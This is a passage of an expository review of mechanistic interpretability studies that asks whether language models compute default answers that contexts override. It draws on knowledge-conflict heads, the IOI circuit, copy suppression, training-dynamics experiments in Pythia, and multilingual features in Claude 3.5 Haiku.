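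### Whether post-training sets the default

Kazei suggests that the default depends on post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The main evidence is a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B, which answered similar numbers of the 784 questions correctly. Llama declined 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly (97.5 per cent), while Qwen declined 147 of its 393 (37 per cent). On PopQA, Llama declined 62.9 per cent of the time. Kazei therefore groups Llama with Haiku as a model that declines by default.

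The developers of Llama 3 describe a training stage that could explain this. They identified questions that the model answered confidently but incorrectly and trained it to decline them. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote the Gemma 2 report as saying that its developers included examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. Gemma 2 2B still answers most questions about unknown entities, so training a model on refusals doesn't guarantee that it will decline by default. The amount and type of such training may matter more than whether it happened.

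Kazei also groups Gemma 2 with Haiku, based on Ferrando and colleagues' steering results. But the refusal rates measured by Che and Li and by Galeone and colleagues suggest that the 2-billion-parameter version belongs closer to Qwen.

Comparing model families can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the families also differ in pretraining data and architecture. The Pickleball example can't either, since it changes the prompt's format but not the model. Galeone and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction tuning. They measured the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction for refusing, and found the two almost perpendicular in both versions, with cosines of 0.1197 and 0.1200. They conclude that pretraining creates the gap between detecting an unknown name and acting on it. But they took both directions from the unembedding matrix,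 so the match may show only that instruction tuning barely changed that matrix. The match also doesn't show which response either version gives by default.

Given the features Ferrando and colleagues found in base models, the most likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training sets how much evidence of familiarity it needs before it answers. If so, the default would be a matter of degree, and could vary with the model, the relation being asked about, and the format of the question.

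To test this, researchers could give one base model several kinds of post-training and ask each version the same questions in the same conversation format. They could also track a single model through post-training, as Yao and colleagues tracked number agreement through pretraining. If the response to invented names changed from guessing to declining while the familiarity features stayed the same, that would be good evidence that post-training sets the default.

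## Stored facts against a context that contradicts them

Suppose a model has to supply the next word after "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model learned in training that Apple developed the iPhone, but it can also copy "Google" from the previous sentence. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The stored fact could be a default that the false statement overrides, the two could compete on equal terms, or a gate could select which one the model uses.

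The stored fact looks like the default if we consider only behaviour, because the model answers "Apple" when the false statement is absent. Most studies of these conflicts ensure this by keeping only facts that the model gets right without contradiction. But "Apple" also depends on a cue, the word "iPhone". If both that word and the false statement were missing, little would favour Apple over Google except how common the two names are. In the earlier notation, the stored fact is part of b if "iPhone" belongs to the sentence frame, and a rival cue otherwise.

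It seems reasonable to treat "iPhone" as part of the frame, since every question about the iPhone mentions it and few come with a false statement. But this makes the stored fact a default partly by definition. Circuit studies can show something more substantial, such as whether the network still computes "Apple" when the context contradicts it, and whether the false statement suppresses that answer or only gives another answer a higher score.

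### A head for memory and a head for context

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) describes a search for single attention heads that favour either the stored fact or the context. The researchers paired countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Pythia-1.4b gave the false capital 26 per cent of the time and the real one 43 per cent. It gave the real one more often for countries that were common in its training text, as one would expect if a better-learned fact contributes more to the sum.

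The team calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads directly favoured the real capital over the false one. They chose a "memory head" and an "in-context head" from the strongest candidates, then multiplied each head's output by various factors. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals to 86.2 per cent and cut the share of real ones to 4 per cent. A negative factor reverses a head's contribution instead of removing it, so this test has the same weakness as the interventions on Haiku.

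Getting the model to answer from memory more often was much harder. The best attempt raised the share of answers that gave the real capital from 43 to 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

The memory head was also specific to its task. The team tried the same scaling on CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects, including the makers of products. The model gave fewer answers from memory and fewer from the context, and more that were neither. The head mainly promotes geographical words, so it may have no part in recalling who developed the iPhone.

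### Where "Apple" and "Google" separate

The iPhone prompt comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which uses 10,000 prompts of this form built from CounterFact. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96 per cent of them, and Pythia-6.9B in about 70 per cent.

The team applied GPT-2's unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see where the two answers arise. In the early layers, the signal for "Apple" is strongest at the word "iPhone", and the signal for "Google" is strongest at the word "Google". At the end of the prompt, the average logits of both answers rise from below 1 to around 15, and the false answer scores higher after the fifth layer. The stored answer therefore seems to reach the output, where the false answer outscores it. But these logits don't show how much higher "Apple" would have scored without the false statement.

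Attention contributed more to the gap than the MLPs did. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 copy "Google" to the end of the prompt. Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, account for about 70 per cent of the head contributions that favour "Apple". These two heads attend to "Google" rather than "iPhone", and they favour "Apple" mostly by lowering the logit of "Google", without specifically raising that of "Apple".

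Ablating both heads cut the share of prompts on which the stored fact won from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share to about 50 per cent. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent. The team altered the attention weights after the softmax, so the weights no longer summed to 1, which never happens in normal operation.

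These heads may not respond to falsehood at all. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the possibility that they suppress any copying from the context, in which case they would also suppress "Apple" after the true statement "iPhone was developed by Apple". It cites signs that the layer-10 head has this more general role, which other researchers call copy suppression.

The size of the override also depends on the prompt. Dotsinski (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B. The logit of the false answer also fell markedly when the prompt didn't repeat the false statement word for word, or when it opened with a word other than "Redefine". Some of GPT-2's tendency to answer "Google" therefore probably comes from a general tendency to continue repeated phrases, whether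 or not they state facts.

### Removing one set of heads or the other

Ortu and colleagues ablated the heads that oppose "Google". A more direct test for a default is to remove the heads that copy "Google" and see whether "Apple" returns. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on capital cities in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, using eight models with up to 13 billion parameters.

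They ranked heads by comparing each conflicting prompt with a version in which a placeholder replaced the false capital, which removes the cue without supplying another. They then pruned selected heads by setting their outputs to zero. Pruning "context heads" was meant to favour the stored answer, and pruning "memory heads" was meant to favour the answer in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of stored answers, then the percentage of answers from the context.

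| Model | Intact | Context heads pruned | Memory heads pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 / 40.8 | 97.9 / 0.6 | 27.5 / 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 / 62.5 | 93.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 / 53.7 | 98.1 / 1.2 | 1.6 / 97.4 |
| Average of eight models | 49.7 / 50.3 | 93.7 / – | – / 88.8 |

On average, the intact models gave the stored answer about as often as the one in the context, but the balance varied greatly with the prompt. Llama 2 7B gave the stored answer for 18.8 per cent of questions about official languages and 46.3 per cent of those about capitals. When a longer passage stated the false capital, the model gave the stored answer 95.5 per cent of the time.

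With the context heads pruned, Llama 2 7B gave the stored answer almost every time, including on many prompts where it had previously given the context's answer. A default would predict this, but so would symmetric competition, because the question still names the country. The result is stronger evidence against a gate. If the network selected a source early and computed only that source's answer, pruning the context heads should often have left it with no answer. The stored answer must have been available, or at least easy to recover, even on prompts where the model had followed the context.

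Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL both statements, first the true capital and then the false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6 per cent of the time. Since the two statements should roughly cancel out, this is good evidence that the model favours the stored fact. But when the team blocked attention to different parts of the prompt, the results unexpectedly suggested that the model was copying the true capital from the context rather than recalling it. The stored fact may have determined which statement the model copied.

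Pruning GPT-2 XL's context heads also had some effect on questions that weren't about capitals. It raised the share of stored answers from 42.2 to 74.4 per cent on questions about official languages, but only from 37.2 to 50.9 per cent on another dataset, about countries. Jin and colleagues call the heads universal, which seems too strong for the second result. Yu and colleagues' geographical head suggests instead that there are separate heads for each subject. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) warns against inferring separate mechanisms from such differences, because two searches can return head sets that barely overlap even if the mechanisms aren't separate.

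### A direction that selects the source

Minder and colleagues tested whether a model can control which source it uses, which none of these studies of heads did. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that should make the model answer the iPhone prompt with "Google" at one setting and "Apple" at the other.

The order of events in the network is part of the evidence that this direction is a gate. The team copied the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from a run with the instruction to use the context into a run with the instruction to ignore it, and vice versa. Both changes switched the answer, but the answer from the context became readable only after layer 24.

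The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which suggests that the team's fine-tuning did not create the gate. With no examples or written instructions, setting the direction by hand made that model give both the right stored answer and the right context answer for 73 per cent of pairs, well above what written instructions achieved. In the base model, it failed completely without examples in the prompt but worked well with ten. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each have a similar direction of their own.

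This is strong evidence that a gate exists, but weaker evidence that it determines the answer when a prompt, like the iPhone one, includes no instruction about which source to trust. To call memory or context the default, we would need to know the value along the direction on such a prompt, and whether setting it to neutral changes the answer. The gate and the sum could also work together, with the gate setting the weight of each source's contribution.

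### Heads that change sides

The division into memory heads and context heads assumes that each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong tested this assumption in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) with three kinds of prompt. The first contained a question and nothing that contradicted the stored answer. The second added a single false sentence, as in the iPhone example. The third added a coherent paragraph of persuasive evidence for the false answer, which for the iPhone might describe how Google's engineers designed it.

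They first zeroed whole layers of a Gemma model on questions about capitals. On the plain questions, removing almost any layer made the stored answer less likely. With a single false sentence in the prompt, some removals made the stored answer more likely and others made it less likely. With a coherent paragraph, removing almost any layer made it more likely. Only 6 of the model's 26 attention layers and one of its MLPs had the same effect on all three kinds of prompt. Removing them made the stored answer more likely each time.

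Individual heads were no more consistent. The team identified the four strongest memory heads on single false sentences, then zeroed those heads on coherent paragraphs. If a head supports memory, zeroing it should make the answer in the context more likely. The table shows the change in that answer's probability.

| Head removed | One false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
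| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four memory heads became context heads when the false claim came with more support. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both kinds of information at once, and that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

Self-repair could also explain the reversals, since it could make a head that always writes towards the stored answer appear to switch to the context's answer. Either way, testing a head on one type of prompt isn't enough to establish whether it belongs to a default pathway or an override.

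The effects of zeroing heads aren't additive either. On the coherent paragraphs, zeroing the best single head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and zeroing the best three raised it to 0.24. Zeroing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten raised it when zeroed alone.

Pruning can also damage ordinary recall. In one model, a version of Jin and colleagues' method raised the share of stored answers on coherent paragraphs from 0.2 to 42.4 per cent, averaged over six datasets, but lowered accuracy on questions with no contradiction from 78.1 to 61.2 per cent. This drop suggests that the pruned heads do more than process the context.

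More recent work casts doubt on the fixed division. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' results as a reason why Yu and colleagues' heads don't generalise well, and why changing one head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied conflicts in which both answers come from memory. Li and colleagues' steering method, which scales the outputs of selected heads, succeeded there at rates from 0.839 to 0.994 on synthetic biographies. The method therefore can't depend on a distinction between memory and context. It may act on late heads that influence the choice between any two candidate answers.

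### Forbidding the right answer

A context can also rule out a stored answer without supplying another. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully with one word but never to say a forbidden word. In one prompt, they asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and forbade "California".

The control prompt forbade an irrelevant word, such as "Florida", so both prompts contained the same kind of instruction. Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one. The prompt contains no rival answer for the model to copy, so the instruction must lower the score of the stored answer relative to everything else. This makes it a clearer case of suppression than the false statement about Google.

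The team divided the 7-billion-parameter model's final residual stream into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. They took each component's output from the prompt that forbade the right answer and inserted it into the run that forbade a wrong one, one component at a time. They ranked the components by how strongly this suppressed the right answer, then inserted them together, starting with the strongest. On average, the top 35 were enough to suppress the right answer as strongly as all 1,057 did. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 needed 36 and 34.

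These 35 components are only part of the circuit. The method measures only what each component writes directly to the output, so it leaves out the earlier computation that determines what the component suppresses. Some of the remaining 1,022 components push towards the forbidden word, and their effects must roughly cancel those of the weaker suppressors among the rest.

The 35 components are 28 attention heads and 7 MLPs. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.64 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 0.86 per cent for the other heads, and they tend to lower the score of whatever word they attend to. But the 28 heads vary widely, with the strongest giving the forbidden word 57.1 per cent of its attention and another giving it 0.04 per cent. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain how even one of these heads finds the forbidden word, and describe the mechanism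 as closer to a set of messy heuristics than a simple algorithm.

The team exploited one of those heuristics. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 per cent. They then changed the opening of the prompt from "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California". The probability fell to 17.7 per cent, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Resetting only the strongest suppressing head made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3 per cent, so the override can act on a word that the prompt does not forbid.

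### Context that contradicts nothing

All these experiments compare one kind of context with another or intervene while the context is present, so they don't show how much of the damage to "Apple" comes from the contradiction and how much from having any sentence before the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied irrelevant sentences, which offer no rival answer. Their example is the change in the logit for "Berlin" when different text precedes the prompt "The capital of Germany is".

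| Text before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The apparent effect of the contradiction depends on the comparison sentence. A false statement about Germany lowers the score for "Berlin" only slightly more than a sentence about computers does, so most of the drop could be unrelated to the contradiction. But the sentence about France, which has the same form as the false statement, raises the score by 1.8, and the false statement leaves the score 4.4 lower than the France sentence does. These figures come from a single question, so they are more useful for choosing an experiment's controls than for measuring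 the override.

The team traced the effect of irrelevant text in five open models. Information about the subject stayed intact at the subject's position, so the extra sentence didn't erase what the model had retrieved about Germany. The team then looked for "intrusion heads", which attend to the irrelevant sentence and contribute less to the right answer when it is present. The logit for "Berlin" falls mainly because these heads contribute less from the question itself. They also write words related to the distraction into the residual stream, but what they write from the irrelevant sentence has almost no direct effect on that logit.

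An added sentence can also weaken a default by drawing attention away from the words that support the stored answer, which is different from both suppression and promotion. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so attention paid to the added sentence leaves less for those words. In the iPhone prompt, the false statement could lower the score of "Apple" in this way while other heads copy "Google".

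Kukreja and colleagues tested the idea by preventing about ten heads in each model from attending to the context at the point where the model predicts its answer. Across four models and four tasks with added distractions, this recovered an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy and largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also read useful context, recovered only about 30 per cent. They didn't run this test on contradictions, so we don't yet know whether the same heads weaken "Apple" when the prompt names Google.

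*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) suggests that models now follow a context that contradicts a stored fact almost regardless of how strongly they have stored the fact. When a single source contradicted the stored answer, four of the five models tested followed the source in 96.7 to 100 per cent of cases where their confidence in the stored answer was lowest, and in 94.0 to 98.7 per cent where it was highest. This appears to conflict with the frequency effect that Yu and colleagues found, but the stored fact may still be contributing. When the context's answer leads by a wide margin, a stronger stored fact can narrow the gap between the logits without changing many answers.

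### Which structure fits

The default-and-override description fits the iPhone prompt best, if "iPhone" counts as part of the frame. The question alone produces "Apple". Pruning studies suggest that the stored answer stays available when the context contradicts it, and GPT-2 XL strongly favored the stored answer when the context stated both. The override seems to work mainly by promoting "Google", which attention heads copy until it outscores "Apple". The score for "Apple" also drops somewhat because the model attends less to the question. The instruction not to say "Apple" would be a case where the override suppresses the default.

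The evidence doesn't support the idea that the default and override circuits have separate parts. The attention heads that Li and colleagues studied change roles with the strength of the false claim, and some heads in GPT-2 favour the stored fact without recalling it. "Symmetric competition" is still a fair description if we treat "iPhone" as a cue, but the competition isn't evenly matched, since the share of stored answers ranges from almost none to over 95 per cent depending on the model and the prompt.

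A gate probably operates as well, at least in models that can follow an instruction about which source to use. The main open question is whether the gate also resolves conflicts when there is no instruction. One could test this by giving a current model the iPhone question by itself, after an irrelevant sentence, and after the false statement, and recording both logits and the gate's value in each case. If the false statement changed the gate's value and resetting it restored the answer "Apple", the false statement would be overriding the stored fact by changing which source the model uses. If the model still answered "Google" after the reset, copying would be enough to explain the result.

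## Copying names and suppressing the repeated one

The two GPT-2 small heads that lower the score of "Google" in the iPhone prompt also lower the score of the right answer in an earlier, better-known circuit. That circuit handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model copies a name from the sentence and avoids the one that appears twice. Experiments in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) suggest that the model has no default name to override when it suppresses "John", although "John" would be a plausible default because the sentence mentions him more often.

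### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. In this section, "logit difference" means the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these sentences was 3.56.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces one connection at a time with its value from a counterfactual prompt. Here that prompt contained three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. The search found 26 attention heads, which work in roughly this order:

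1. At the second "John", some early heads attend to the first "John" and others to the word just after it. Both kinds write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John"), carry this signal to the end of the prompt. They change what later heads look for, so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to a name and raise its score. On average they give "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention.
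4. Two negative name mover heads in layers 10 and 11 also attend to names but lower their scores. These are the heads that oppose "Google".

Another eight heads, the backup name movers, mostly take over the copying when the usual name movers are missing.

The inhibition heads therefore suppress "John" by changing where the copying heads attend, which is one step earlier than where the instruction in *Forbidden Facts* acted to suppress "California".

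### A near-even split without the inhibition heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all four inhibition heads from the isolated circuit, the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from about 3.1 to 0.24. If these were the only candidates, that difference would give "Mary" a 56 per cent chance. If "John" were the default, removing the heads should have made the model predict "John".

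In another experiment, the team kept the inhibition heads in the full model but changed their outputs. These outputs carry two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. By replacing them with outputs from altered prompts, the team could make each signal point to "John", as it normally does, or to "Mary". They could also make the identity signal point to an unrelated name. The table gives the logit difference in each case.

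| Identity signal | Position signal points to "John" | Position signal points to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues approximate these results with a sum:

logit difference = 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each signal counts as +1 if it points to "John", −1 if it points to "Mary", and 0 if it points to an unrelated name. The formula has no constant term, so b, the logit difference with no cue present, is zero. Fitting a constant to the six results would give 0.28, close to the 0.24 that remained after the removal. Both values slightly favor "Mary", the opposite of what a default of "John" would produce.

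This is close to symmetric competition, in which repeating either name counts against it. If so, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary", such as "Mary had a good day", should weaken the model's preference for "Mary". Adding one cut the logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" on 23.4 per cent of prompts. An extra sentence about "John" left that figure at 0.4 per cent.

The averages could hide smaller defaults. The prompts use random names in both orders, so a preference for "Mary" as a common word, or for whichever name comes first, would cancel out. The model could clearly favour one name on each prompt and still average near zero. Damage elsewhere in the network can also make the model favour "John". Removing every MLP after the first layer gave a logit difference of −1.1, but removing so much of the model makes the cause hard to identify.

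Copying a name can still be the circuit's default operation, even if no particular name is its default answer. The experiments used mean ablation over prompts with three different names, which preserves the general tendency to output a name. Without the inhibition signal, the circuit probably still copies a name from the sentence but doesn't strongly favor either one.

### A head that suppresses copying

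The negative heads are harder to explain because they make the model worse at this task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the layer-10 head on ordinary web text and found that it has a much more general role.

The paper's example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict that the next word will be "love", copied from the context. The layer-10 head responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" in the prompt and lowering the score of "love" as the next word. This makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The head does this only when the model already predicts a word and that word appears earlier in the text.

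The team first checked the weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7 per cent, a prediction of a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. These tests use idealised inputs, so the team also tested how much of the head's effect on real text this mechanism could explain.

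They removed everything the head writes except what copy suppression requires. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own scores. They then compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

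share explained = 1 − (average change with only copy suppression kept) / (average change with the head's contribution removed)

The team measured each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result was 76.9 per cent.

That figure depends on the measure. When the team used the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) instead, copy suppression explained 45 per cent. The original test also lets the head attend normally, then discards whatever falls outside the mechanism. When the team calculated the head's attention solely from how strongly the model predicted each word, it recovered 25 per cent of the effect, or 61 per cent after including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token. So copy suppression is probably the head's main role, though the team's account of when the head acts is weaker than its account of what the head does.

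This explains the head's behaviour on IOI. The name movers predict "Mary", a word in the prompt, so the head attends to "Mary" and suppresses that prediction. Removing both negative heads from the isolated circuit raises the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07. The same mechanism may also explain the iPhone result.

Copy suppression is therefore not an override in the sense used so far, because the layer-10 head can suppress a word without evidence that the word is wrong, and it usually doesn't reverse the model's choice. McDougall and colleagues suggest that it may exist to correct indiscriminate copying or to reduce overconfidence. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. A component that lowers an answer's logit is thus only weak evidence that the answer is a default.

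### What backup heads do to an ablation

Removing all three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary", reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent because other heads changed what they wrote. This is called self-repair, and McDougall and colleagues measured how much of it comes from copy suppression. They compared every later component's contribution before and after the removal and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation. Without the name movers, "Mary" was a weaker prediction, so these heads had less to suppress.

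The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop. They don't seem to be responding to the strength of the prediction itself, because most of them barely changed when the team removed the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues suggested that backups may result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

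The figures of 5 and 39 per cent come from 2022 and 2023 studies of one task in GPT-2 small, and other models may compensate for ablations to a different degree. Even so, the figures show how an ablation can hide a default. Suppose Model A, the earlier example with a default of "his", had a backup that restored 95 per cent of the female pathway's contribution. Cutting the pathway on the princess prompt would then change the score only from −1.5 to about −1.4. The model would still predict "her", and a researcher might conclude that the pathway overrode nothing.

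Ablation can also exaggerate a default, either by removing heads that suppress it or because the heads that take over promote a different answer from the ones they replace. One of GPT-2's eight backup heads, for example, normally favours the repeated name. If such a head became stronger after an ablation, the damaged model could favour an answer that the intact model doesn't.

One way to separate these effects is to run the ablation twice, once normally and once with all later heads fixed at their values from the intact run. The fixed heads can't respond to the damage, so the difference between the two results measures how much they normally repair. Removing several components together also helps, and it can reveal gaps in the circuit. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the isolated circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case they found, the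 circuit's logit difference was 3.09 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 when no heads were removed.

### A period when models prefer the repeated name

A model may favour the repeated name early in training even if it has no default name once trained. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested saved checkpoints of three Pythia models. Accuracy at choosing between the two names began near 50 per cent, fell well below it, and later rose to nearly 100 per cent. The lowest values were 31.7 per cent for the 160-million-parameter model, 29.3 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model and 36.3 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model, all within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps.

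During the dip, the models' relative preference between the two names changes, but they do not usually answer "John". At the dip's lowest point, the smallest model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4 per cent and the right name 1.2 per cent. On 98.67 per cent of prompts, its top prediction was neither name. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout.

Dahiya and Blondin checked whether the dip depended on their choice of model or prompts. It appeared in all nine further training runs they examined, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. It also appeared with new names and templates, with names two tokens long, and in 34 sentences written by hand with more varied wording. Picking the worst checkpoint could exaggerate the dip, so they chose the checkpoint with one set of names and measured the dip with another. The same checkpoint was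 worst for both sets.

The preference for "John" depends on the repetition, though it looks like a default that the model later learns to override. In a few early layers, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the smallest model's internal state at the second "John" with either the state from a prompt that had a different name there or random numbers of the same overall size. The table shows the logit difference.

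| Checkpoint | Intact | State from another name | Random state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.167 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −0.336 |

Without the information at the second "John", the model has only a weak preference at either stage. The repetition pushes it towards "John" early in training and strongly towards "Mary" by the end. Replacing the second "John" in the prompt with a third name gives a similar result, raising accuracy at step 2,000 from 30.9 to 50.4 per cent, about an even split. So "John" isn't the model's default even during the dip, and training changes how the model responds to the repetition.

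### Whether copying comes before suppression

To find what causes the early preference, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 heads, out of 144, that seemed to push the smallest model towards the wrong name. They replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over many sentences with no repeated name, to avoid inserting a rival name. They used different names and templates for choosing the heads, calculating the averages and measuring the result.

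The replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804, compared with 0.285 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.381 in the largest model. In a stricter test, the right name also had to gain on a third name that was not in the prompt. The improvement on this test was statistically clear in the two smaller models but not in the largest.

These results show that the heads favour the repeated name. To test whether they also copy it, the researchers changed only the information that the heads read from the first "John", substituting another name. In the smallest model, the repeated name's score fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's rose by 2.26. The heads were therefore copying whichever name they read.

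To test whether the result was specific to the chosen heads, the researchers compared them with 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. On a separate set of prompts, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing none of the comparison sets raised it by more than 0.056. The evidence is weaker in another 160-million-parameter model that they trained, where replacing the chosen heads raised the difference by 0.319 and replacing the most effective comparison set raised it by 0.316.

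The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive during the dip. In the smallest model, it gave the second "John" under 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000, 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent at the end of training. The researchers copied the finished head's weights into the same position in the early model. They also tested the finished model with the head's output replaced by its average.

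| Model | Lowest point | Lowest point with the finished head | End of training | End of training without the head's normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | +1.131 |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | +1.337 |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | +1.634 |

Transplanting a single head reversed the early preference in all three models and closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between the lowest point and the end of training. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed at most 11 per cent. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the model below chance, so the head must have learned to do something new rather than just become stronger.

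The last column is another test for a default. With the main suppressing head disabled, all three models still chose the right name, on 78, 90 and 99 per cent of prompts. Other suppressing heads or self-repair may have preserved the right answer, but the test gives no sign of a default.

In these models, harmful copying appears before suppression. The order is clearest in the model that Dahiya and Blondin trained, which has checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Its copying heads had a clear harmful effect by step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads had a clear helpful effect only by step 6,000. These are the first checkpoints at which the effects were statistically reliable, so either mechanism may have started to form earlier. Two separately trained GPT-2 models showed a similar order, though the researchers did not test them for copying heads. At step 1,500, both models favoured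 the repeated name, and disabling the head that would later suppress it had almost no effect.

In the original 160-million-parameter model, the heads that hurt performance early in training later helped produce the right answer, so the finished model doesn't necessarily retain a fixed copying pathway for suppression to override.

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first, but they found that a simple mixture of training examples can produce a similar dip. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 per cent of the examples, the symbols were all different and the model had to repeat the last one, so *x, y, z* led to *z*. In the rest, the third symbol matched the first and the model had to output the middle one, so *a, b, a* led to *b*. In all ten training runs, accuracy on the rarer rule fell below chance at some point during training.

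Unlike IOI, the toy task has a default answer. Changing the first symbol in *a, b, a* to *c* removes the repetition, and the common rule then gives *a*, which the rarer rule had excluded. Removing the repetition from the sentence about Mary and John leaves no such rule for choosing between the two names.

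## English as the default output language

A multilingual model has to choose a language for each word as well as a meaning. English is a more plausible default than either name was in the IOI task, because many models are trained on far more English than any other language. Lindsey and colleagues, who proposed that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, also describe English as the model's default output language. Their main evidence comes from attribution graphs of one question in three languages.

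### The opposite of "small"

The three prompts ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and each ends with an opening quotation mark. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, and most of these features respond to many languages. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the computations overlap less than the activations do.

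Other features track the language of the text. For example, some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, and others to the beginning of a document in Chinese. These language features activate features that promote the word for "large" in the corresponding language.

The team tested whether they could change the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language separately. Each time, they suppressed one group of features in Haiku and activated another in its place.

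| Part changed | Original features | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small size | Heat, from the word "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Those that detect the prompt's language | Those that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

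The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked on the French and Chinese ones. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the same features for these steps in all three languages. But the synonym features needed about four times their normal activation to change the answer, and the team set them to six times.

### Shorter routes to English words

The shared features for largeness often connect more strongly to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific features. In the earlier notation, the shared features contribute to b and push it towards English, so a French or Chinese cue has to outweigh them.

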